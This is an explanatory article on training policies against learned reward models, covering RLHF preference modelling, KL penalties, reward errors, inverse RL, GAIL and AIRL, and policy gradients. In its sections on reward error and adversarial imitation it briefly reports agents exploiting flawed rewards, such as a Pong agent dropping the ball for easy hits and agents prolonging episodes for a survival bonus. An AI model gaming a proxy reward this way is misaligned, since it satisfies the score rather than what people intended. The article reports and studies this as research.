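# Training policies against learned reward models and how reward model errors shape agent behaviour

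## How a policy is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the textbook version, somebody defines the reward in advance, such as the points in a video game or a penalty for every metre a robot strays from its path. For many tasks, nobody can write such a formula. Engineers then train a second program, the reward model, on examples of good behaviour or on people's judgements, and use its output as the reward. Researchers developed the method on game-playing and simulated-robot agents. It later became a standard stage in training language models such as ChatGPT, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because a reward model learns from a limited set of examples, its scores are never exactly right, and its errors also shape what the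 agent learns.

### The reinforcement learning loop

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given what the agent observes, it assigns a probability to each available action. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The observation is the current temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first, the policy turns the heater on or off at random. Turning it on in a cold room tends to earn more reward, so the learning algorithm makes that choice more probable. After many rounds of observing, acting, receiving a reward and updating, the policy becomes sensible.

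The sequence of observations and actions from one run is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. Training searches for the policy π with the highest average return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

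Here τ is a trajectory, and s and a are the situation and the action at each step.

Text generation fits the same scheme. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt plus the text produced so far as the situation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the language model as the policy. Most systems score only the finished response, though, so it is simpler to treat the whole response as one action. A trajectory is then a prompt and its response, and discounting is not needed. Unlike the thermostat, a language model can already write fluent text when reinforcement learning starts.

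### Why people learn the reward, and from what

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct one. A rough substitute often produces behaviour that scores well without completing the task. Having a person score everything the agent does is also impractical, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model can learn from a small number of human judgements and then score all of that experience. In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

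The data are either demonstrations or preference comparisons. A demonstration records a competent person doing the task, while a comparison records which of two trajectories or responses somebody judged better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply with an apology and a new deadline. The comparison pairs that reply with a worse one that advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

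Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task, which rules them out for, say, a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Comparisons require only someone who can recognise a good result, but they provide information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time according to Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Many projects use both. Some methods infer a reward from demonstrations alone. Adversarial imitation, for example, trains the reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's.

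Chaudhari and colleagues argue that ranking responses takes less effort and is more consistent than giving each one an absolute score, such as a mark out of ten. They also argue that it yields more data, since a ranking of N responses contains N(N−1)/2 pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together fixed this. The project used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 without labels, which were used to train the policy against the reward model.

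### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is a verdict on a pair, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each trajectory. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Suppose that response A has an underlying reward r(A), and that a person judging it perceives r(A) plus some random noise. The person prefers A to B when

$$r(A)+\epsilon_A > r(B)+\epsilon_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \epsilon_B-\epsilon_A < r(A)-r(B).$$

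If the two noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of preferring A comes out as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The gap between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first. Similarly, a difference in Elo points between two chess players corresponds to the chance that one beats the other. For a game or robot agent, the score r(A) of a short clip A is the sum of its predicted rewards.

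Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a pair with winner w and loser l, this loss is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

| Score gap, A over B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
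| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Widening a gap that is already correct lowers the loss only slightly, but a confident mistake raises it a lot. The loss is therefore sensitive to errors by labellers, who sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. To allow for this, both Atari studies assumed that 10% of answers are random and replaced the prediction P with 0.9P + 0.05. A gap of 2 then gives a prediction of 84%, and no single label can add more than about 3 to the loss.

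In Christiano and colleagues' system, three processes run at the same time: the policy acts and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it using the predicted rewards, people compare pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories, and the reward model is refitted to all the comparisons so far. InstructGPT's developers ran the stages in sequence instead, and updated the policy with the PPO algorithm.

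### Scale and offset

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the result. For a language model, the added constant can differ between prompts, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that in general a set of comparisons has no unique best-fitting reward function unless one fixes the reward of some reference action beforehand.

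A label records only which option the labeller preferred, not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, rewards of 10 and 11 generate the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data would reveal. If labellers never err, multiplying the reward by any positive number leaves the comparisons unchanged, so they can't determine its scale. If labellers err exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, their error rates also reveal the size of the gaps between rewards, since only a gap of 1 produces a 73% preference. Noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than perfect ones, but only with many labels on every pair and precisely this kind of noise. Even then, the gaps are measured relative to the labellers' own inconsistency,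 so a more careful group with identical tastes would produce wider gaps.

The scale of a learned reward may not suit the learning algorithm, so practitioners normalise the rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. Ibarz and colleagues did so every 100,000 steps with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale. For language models, a common method is to subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do 103, 104 and 105, or 30, 40 and 50. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the ranking but, as *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains, it can change the variance of the gradients, which is how much the updates vary from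 batch to batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes centring the scores earlier, by adding a term to the reward model's loss that penalises an average score away from zero.

### True reward, proxy reward and reward error

The true reward is the one that would express what people want. Chaudhari and colleagues call it the oracular reward, a function that supposedly underlies people's judgements but that nobody can observe directly. Experimenters address this by choosing a task with a known score, such as an Atari game, and hiding the score from the agent. The proxy reward is the one the policy trains on, which here is the reward model's output. A developer can always check that the average proxy reward went up, but outside such experiments there is no direct way to compute whether the average true reward, which is what matters, also went up.

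A reward error is a disagreement between the learned reward and the true reward that goes beyond a change of scale or offset. Ibarz and colleagues use the same standard, under which plotting a perfectly aligned model's reward against the true reward gives a straight line. Suppose a game has three outcomes with true rewards of 0, 6 and 10. A model that outputs 100, 160 and 200 has no error, while one that outputs 0, 10 and 6 ranks the last two outcomes in the wrong order. A model that outputs 0, 6 and 20 ranks all three correctly but is still in error, because it can change which option the agent chooses. If the agent is offered either a certain 6 or a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes, it should take the 6, because the flip is worth 5 on average. Under the learned reward the flip is worth 10, so the agent takes the flip. This is why Skalse and colleagues find purely ordinal information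 insufficient in environments with an element of chance.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a single prompt changes neither the optimisation problem nor the best policy. In a game that can end early, adding the same constant at each step can change the best policy, because it rewards the agent for staying alive. Long tasks do allow potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is some function that is zero where the task ends. For example, a robot might gain a little reward for approaching a door and lose the equivalent for backing away. The additions cancel along the trajectory, leaving only a term for the starting point, so the best policies stay the same.

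Most of a reward model's errors are probably on responses that no one has labelled. Chaudhari and colleagues show that a reward model can reproduce every label and still be wrong elsewhere, because many different functions fit the same data. Labels cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ responses of just ten tokens.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

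Training changes the policy, and developers need a number for how much. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the one training started from:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If training moves the split to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is 0 if the policy doesn't change and 0.69 if it always gives the same response. It is larger when training moves probability onto responses the reference policy rarely gave. If the reference policy had given that response only a 1% chance, always choosing it would produce a divergence of 4.6.

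RLHF for language models commonly subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, equal to β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. The best policy under this penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If π_ref gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the best policy splits 73/27 between them at β = 1. Halving β or doubling all the scores changes the split to 88/12. The scale of the reward therefore matters when there is a KL penalty, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were normalised.

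### Four causes of poor results

When an agent trained this way does badly, several different things may have gone wrong. Ibarz and colleagues separate four of them, and each enters at its own point between what people want and what the agent does:

```
true reward
    |
    |  the labeller wants something other than the true reward
    v
labeller's own goal
    |
    |  the labeller makes mistakes: some labels are wrong
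    v
comparisons
    |
    |  the reward model fails to fit the data
    v
proxy reward
    |
    |  the agent fails to maximise the learned reward
    v
behaviour of the policy
```

To tell the causes apart, the researchers ran most of their experiments with a simulated labeller that always prefers the clip with the higher game score. This removes the first two causes, so any failure must come from the reward model or the agent.

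A reward model that fits its labels poorly has a high loss, but an agent trained on it may still play well. In the racing game Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest value the labels allowed, because the game awards points continuously and the simulated labeller picked a winner between nearly identical clips. The network ignored those small differences and learned the events that matter, such as crashes, and the agent played well. In the submarine game Seaquest, the poor fit did harm because the reward model did not learn from the comparisons how much more it is worth to collect divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies.

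Breakout is a plausible example of an agent failing to maximise its reward. Scores in the game depended heavily on whether the agent happened to discover how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, a trick the human demonstrations never showed.

Human labellers in the study got between 5% and 10% of labels wrong. Simulated errors at those rates made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. In the same game, the labeller's goal also differed from the game's score. The labeller marked down clips in which the character died, which the score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, which sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

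With language models, the upper two causes are much harder to separate because there is no game score to check against. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement must be carelessness and some honest difference of taste, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how much each contributes. Reward models in that project predicted the choices of labellers from their own training groups 72.4% of the time and those of an unseen group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned carried over to other people. But a single score per response still averages over everyone who supplied labels, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that this average may not match any actual person's preferences.

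## Training on a reward inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, needs no reward. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation, so the policy learns only about situations the expert encountered. A small mistake takes the agent somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where another mistake is more likely, and the errors compound. With IRL, the agent can also practise in situations the expert never encountered, because the learned reward scores those too.

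### Why many rewards explain the same demonstrations

Demonstrations never determine a unique reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert behaviour. Most modern methods rule out this solution with a maximum entropy model of the expert. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory τ under this model is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward. If the only two possible routes have rewards of 2 and 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time, just as in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward of zero everywhere would predict random behaviour, which is inconsistent with purposeful demonstrations.

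Fitting the reward means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The probabilities involve a sum over every possible trajectory, which is far too large to compute for a robot, but the gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log p_\phi(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau)]$$

Here φ stands for the reward model's parameters. Each update raises the reward of demonstrated trajectories and lowers the reward of trajectories that the current reward model favours. Training a policy on the current reward can supply samples of the favoured trajectories, so these methods alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy.

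The maximum entropy model does not remove potential shaping. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward contains such a term. The term is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a maze has a junction with a corridor on each side and no way back. In training, the left corridor leads to a goal worth 1 and the right one is a dead end. With γ = 0.9, the expected future reward (the value) is 1 at the goal, 0.9 in the left corridor, 0.81 at the junction and 0 in the right corridor.

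If Φ equals these values, the shaped reward at the junction is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 for going left and 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 for going right. At the goal, shaping cancels the reward of 1. An expert maximising this reward would still go left. Suppose someone then moves the wall so that only the right corridor leads to the goal. A new agent trained on the learned rewards of 0 for left and −0.81 for right would go left into the dead end, whereas an agent trained on the original reward of 1 at the goal would go right.

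### Adversarial imitation step by step

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a given situation and action came from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
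2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of the expert's data and the policy's, learning to tell them apart.
3. A formula converts the discriminator's output into a reward for each of the policy's actions.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of that reward.

Suppose that, in a balanced mixture of expert and policy data, 80% of the examples of braking at a red light come from the expert. An ideal discriminator outputs 0.8 for braking there, so the reward is high and the policy starts to brake more often. This lowers the expert's share of those examples towards a half.

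Researchers have used several formulas in step 3. All of them increase with D, but they differ in sign:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The sign of the reward matters when an episode can end early. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) explains that many implementations give no reward after the end, which amounts to valuing everything after it at zero. With the first formula, every extra step adds a positive reward, so the agent benefits from prolonging the episode whether or not it resembles the expert. With the second, every step adds a negative reward, so the agent benefits from ending the episode quickly. The third can give rewards of either sign. Another remedy is to add an artificial "absorbing state" that the agent enters when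 an episode ends, and to learn a reward for that state too.

When the agent's behaviour matches the expert's, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for everything, so every action gets the same reward. This doesn't affect the agent that has just finished training, but a new agent can't learn anything from that reward.

In practice, training usually stops before the discriminator is perfectly flat, and reusing it can be worse than having no reward signal. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The last discriminator was most recently trained on nearly expert policies and may no longer recognise the poor behaviour of an untrained one, so a policy starting from scratch gets misleading rewards. They propose averaging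 discriminators from different stages of training, and limiting the information the discriminator receives about the next state to keep the dynamics out of the reward.

### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) presented in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changes the discriminator so that a usable reward remains at the end. Instead of an unrestricted network, it uses

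$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Since the policy's probability is already in the formula, f does not have to go flat for D to reach 0.5. Substituting this D into the third reward formula gives

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).$$

The policy therefore maximises f plus a bonus for varied actions, which is the maximum entropy objective. When the policy matches the expert, D = 0.5, so exp(f) must equal the expert's probability of taking the action. For a maximum entropy expert, the logarithm of that probability is the advantage A*, which is how much better the action is than the expert's average in that situation.

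The advantage is a perfectly good reward in the training environment, but it's also the reward that failed in the maze. For a true reward that depends only on the situation, and dynamics without randomness, it breaks down into

$$A^*(s,a)=r(s)+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

where V* is the value. This is the true reward plus shaping. AIRL gives f the same structure:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

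One network, g, takes only the current situation as input, while a second network, h, represents the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that under these conditions g equals the true reward and h equals the value, each up to a constant. In the maze, g would assign 1 to the goal and 0 elsewhere (plus that constant), while h would encode that the left corridor is promising. Developers can then discard h and train a new agent on g in the altered maze, where the agent learns which corridor is now worth taking.

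The proof also requires every pair of situations to be linked through a chain of common predecessors. Otherwise, g could still include shaping that adds different amounts to parts of the environment that the demonstrations never connect.

### Transfer experiments

In a first test, Fu and colleagues generated small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward. When g also took the action as input, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead, and an agent trained on that advantage under new dynamics did only slightly better than chance.

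The larger tests used simulated bodies. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved between training and testing. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently, while the others favoured the old route, which was now blocked. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It scored an average of 130 over five runs. Transferring a GAIL policy directly gave −59, and an earlier adversarial IRL method that compares whole trajectories gave about −44. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward was good enough to produce a new gait but yielded less than half the achievable score.

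State-only rewards also have a drawback when the environment stays the same. On the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. GAIL scored 1,643. A state-only reward can't directly penalise an action, for example for wasting energy. Arnob notes the same trade-off and tries to find a single configuration that does well at both imitation and transfer.

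### When transfer holds

Later attempts to reproduce AIRL's transfer often did poorly. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that the choice of policy optimiser caused this. PPO, which learns from fresh trajectories, gave a more stable reward than SAC, which also reuses trajectories from earlier policies. Once the reward was fixed, SAC's data efficiency became an advantage. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new agent with SAC came close to training on the true reward in all five of their transfer tasks, which included longer legs for the ant and more complicated mazes.

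The theoretical argument is less convincing. It replaces AIRL's linking condition with the requirement that P minus the identity matrix have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another. Random matrix theory shows that large random environments almost always meet this requirement. But P can meet it even if two buttons do exactly the same thing everywhere in the training environment, in which case the expert's choice between them reveals nothing about the reward. The learned reward could then be badly wrong in a new environment where the buttons do different things.

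Another approach is to collect demonstrations in several environments. Earlier theory showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gives a method for choosing which environments to use. For each available environment, the method estimates how much the best policy would change if part of the reward changed. A large change means that demonstrations there would reveal a lot about that part, while no number of demonstrations would help if the policy wouldn't change at all. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the method collects each new demonstration in the environment it estimates will be most informative.

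After the warm-up, the guaranteed worst-case loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. An environment outside the set can involve parts of the reward that no demonstration in the set reveals, which adds an error that more demonstrations from the set can't remove.

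With 100 random mazes to choose from, a version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When walls block every goal, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. The researchers also trained on sets of ten small random environments and tested on 1,000 new ones after 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss relative to the expert, multiplied by 100:

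| How the demonstrations were used | Training environments evenly different | Some similar, some unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several environments instead of one, and choosing them carefully matters mainly when some are redundant. Inferring a reward from a single environment was no better than cloning. The version with the guarantee was slightly worse than the one without. The problems were also small, with a finite list of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, so the results don't yet show that the method works with neural-network rewards on a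 robot.

### Which design choices matter

Papers on adversarial imitation usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what produced an improvement. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one configurable system covering more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly sampled settings. The ten tasks involved five simulated walking or running bodies and a five-fingered robot hand. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept to make imitation harder. Agents were scored on their average performance throughout training, so learning quickly raised the score.

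Rescaling the observations often had more effect than the choice of reward formula or optimiser, and it could help or harm depending on the task. The absorbing state was crucial in tasks where episodes vary in length. The always-positive formula, −log(1 − D), did much better than the others without the absorbing state, but lost that advantage when it was included. The researchers conclude that much of what looked like imitation came from the bonus for staying alive.

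The optimisers SAC, TD3 and D4PG, which all reuse stored experience, performed about equally well, while PPO needed far more interaction to reach the same level. Orsini and colleagues measured how quickly an agent learns the original task, whereas Zhang and colleagues preferred PPO for extracting a reward to use elsewhere, so the two findings are compatible.

A discriminator that becomes too accurate makes the policy's task harder, so researchers usually regularise it. Specialised techniques worked barely better than dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning. On the four easiest bodies, good results needed no explicit regularisation, although without it the discriminator's best learning rate could be more than 100 times lower than the policy's. A small discriminator with one hidden layer was enough. Starting from a behaviourally cloned policy helped little, because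 the untrained discriminator's early rewards quickly made it worse.

### The case for simpler methods

The need for so much tuning is an argument against adversarial training. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave adversarial and non-adversarial methods the same tuning budget on four simulated robots, and recommended trying the non-adversarial ones first. Their best overall performer, generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), has no discriminator to train. It uses a fixed similarity measure to reward actions that resemble the expert's data and, optionally, to penalise actions that resemble the policy's own data.

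| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |

Behavioural cloning, which needs no reward or reinforcement learning, beat both adversarial methods on three of the four robots. GMMIL was more consistent, but it compares every action with all the stored data and used over 10 GB of memory, about ten times as much as the others.

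GAIL's near-total failure on Hopper probably isn't inherent to the method, since Orsini and colleagues got excellent results from adversarial imitation on a version of the same robot in a different simulator. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used PPO throughout and left out the absorbing state. On Walker2D, PPO scored only 536 even when trained on the true reward, less than half the demonstrations' score, so some of the low scores there must be due to the optimiser. The comparison is still useful to someone who can't tune thousands of configurations, because cloning gives them an easy first test of whether they need a learned reward.

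### Demonstration-based rewards for language models

Language model developers already use behavioural cloning under another name. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make the demonstrated responses more probable, one token at a time. Zeng and colleagues describe how to learn a reward from the same responses. The aim is to find a reward whose best policy, under a KL penalty, makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates:

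1. The current model answers each prompt. The reward model then trains on pairs with the demonstration as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, using the same loss as for human comparisons.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the language model on the new reward, with a KL penalty. The new model supplies the losing answers for the next round.

This is close to adversarial imitation, with the reward model as the discriminator. It creates preference data without anybody comparing responses. A related method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), uses the same artificial pairs but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

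The tutorial's experiment took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of demonstration dialogues, and trained it further on the same dialogues, so any improvement came from getting more out of the same data. The starting model scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored out of 10. One round of IRL raised this to 6.33 and a second to 6.60. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. One small model and 80 questions are weak evidence of the size of the benefit, but IRL did learn something from the dialogues that supervised fine-tuning had missed.

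The likely reason is that plain fine-tuning trains the model only on good text, without comparing its own mistakes to the demonstrations. A reward model is trained on both the demonstrations and the model's own answers, and can then score answers that no demonstrator wrote. The robotics argument about compounding errors applies less clearly here. Zeng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that cloning becomes much worse as tasks get longer, but also a more recent result that it doesn't if training minimises the cloning loss exactly, which isn't possible for a large neural network. Changed dynamics are also less of a concern, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result.

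Demonstrations can also supplement human comparisons, as they did in the Atari experiments. A reward model trained on both kinds of data correctly ranked 72.6% of the pairs in a standard test, compared with 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%.

### Irrelevant differences and demonstrators' mistakes

Most of these experiments used synthetic demonstrations. Fu and colleagues and Arulkumaran and Lillrank took theirs from agents trained on the true reward, and a language model wrote the UltraChat dialogues. Orsini and colleagues also used recordings of people controlling the robot hand to open a door and hammer a nail. They found that the AIRL reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), worked best with synthetic demonstrations, but −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. Letting the discriminator see actions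 usually helped with synthetic data and hurt with human data. These results show that a method that does best on synthetic demonstrations can do clearly worse than the alternatives on human ones, though the specific recommendations may not generalise because there were only two human tasks.

One cause is that people could stop recording when they considered the task finished, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. However well it opened the door, the agent could not reproduce the human mixture of situations, and a discriminator could identify it by its speed or by what it did afterwards. The AIRL formula corresponds to a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the agent ever enters a situation the expert never enters. The measure behind −log(1 − D) has an upper limit, which the researchers suspect is why that formula worked better. Human data also needed smaller discriminators,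 lower learning rates and more regularisation, all of which make it harder to memorise a demonstrator's quirks.

The same problem can occur with language models. If the demonstrations are consistently longer than the model's own answers, or begin with a stock phrase, the reward model can tell the two apart without learning anything about quality. The algorithm also labels the demonstration as the winner of each pair even when the model's answer is better, so the method depends on high-quality demonstrations.

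A demonstrator's mistakes shape the inferred reward in the same way as their skills. The maximum entropy model allows for random slips but treats consistent habits as preferences. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee that weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the model assumes. People controlling the robot hand sometimes paused to think, which makes doing nothing look like expert behaviour, and some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed altogether. In the door task, some people stopped just before the door was fully open, and an agent that imitated them perfectly would stop there too.

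## Choosing the algorithm that updates the policy

A reinforcement learning algorithm converts the reward model's scores into changes to the policy's parameters. Any standard algorithm can do this, but the choice affects how much experience and memory training needs. It also affects how much one wrong score changes the updates for other responses, because several of these algorithms compare each response's score with the others in its batch.

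### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods sample behaviour from the current policy, score it, and make the high-scoring behaviour more probable. For a language model, where y is a response and θ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y) makes the response y more probable. Each sampled response contributes its own gradient to the update, weighted by its reward. The formula doesn't involve the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a neural network, a game or a person.

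REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, applies this formula directly, and its updates are noisy. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two responses with rewards of 10 and 11. REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever one it samples, almost as strongly for the worse one, so the policy comes to favour the better one only over many samples. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, a reward of 10 is good or bad only relative to something else. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 turns the two rewards into −0.5 and +0.5, so sampling either response makes the better one more likely. The average gradient stays the same because the probabilities must sum to one, which makes the baseline's effects cancel out on average.

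The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and how they keep a single update from changing the policy too much.

### Games and robots

In a game, the consequences of an action arrive over many later steps, and some situations are better than others whatever the agent does. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value V(s) of each situation. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action that leads from s to s′ is

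$$A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

If the critic predicts 5.0 now, the action earns 1, and the critic predicts 4.5 for the next situation, then with γ = 0.99 the advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 − 5.0, or about 0.46. The action went better than expected, so A2C makes it more probable and raises the critic's prediction. A2C uses each batch of experience once and then discards it, so it needs little memory but a lot of game time.

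A batch describes what happened under the old policy, so a large update can take the agent into situations where the measured advantages no longer hold. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the size of the step:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,A\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta$$

The ratio reweights the old data to suit the new policy, and the constraint defines the trust region where this reweighting is reliable. TRPO's theory guarantees improvement if the steps are small enough. Solving the constrained problem requires information about the objective's curvature, which is practical to compute for a small robot controller but difficult to scale to a large language model.

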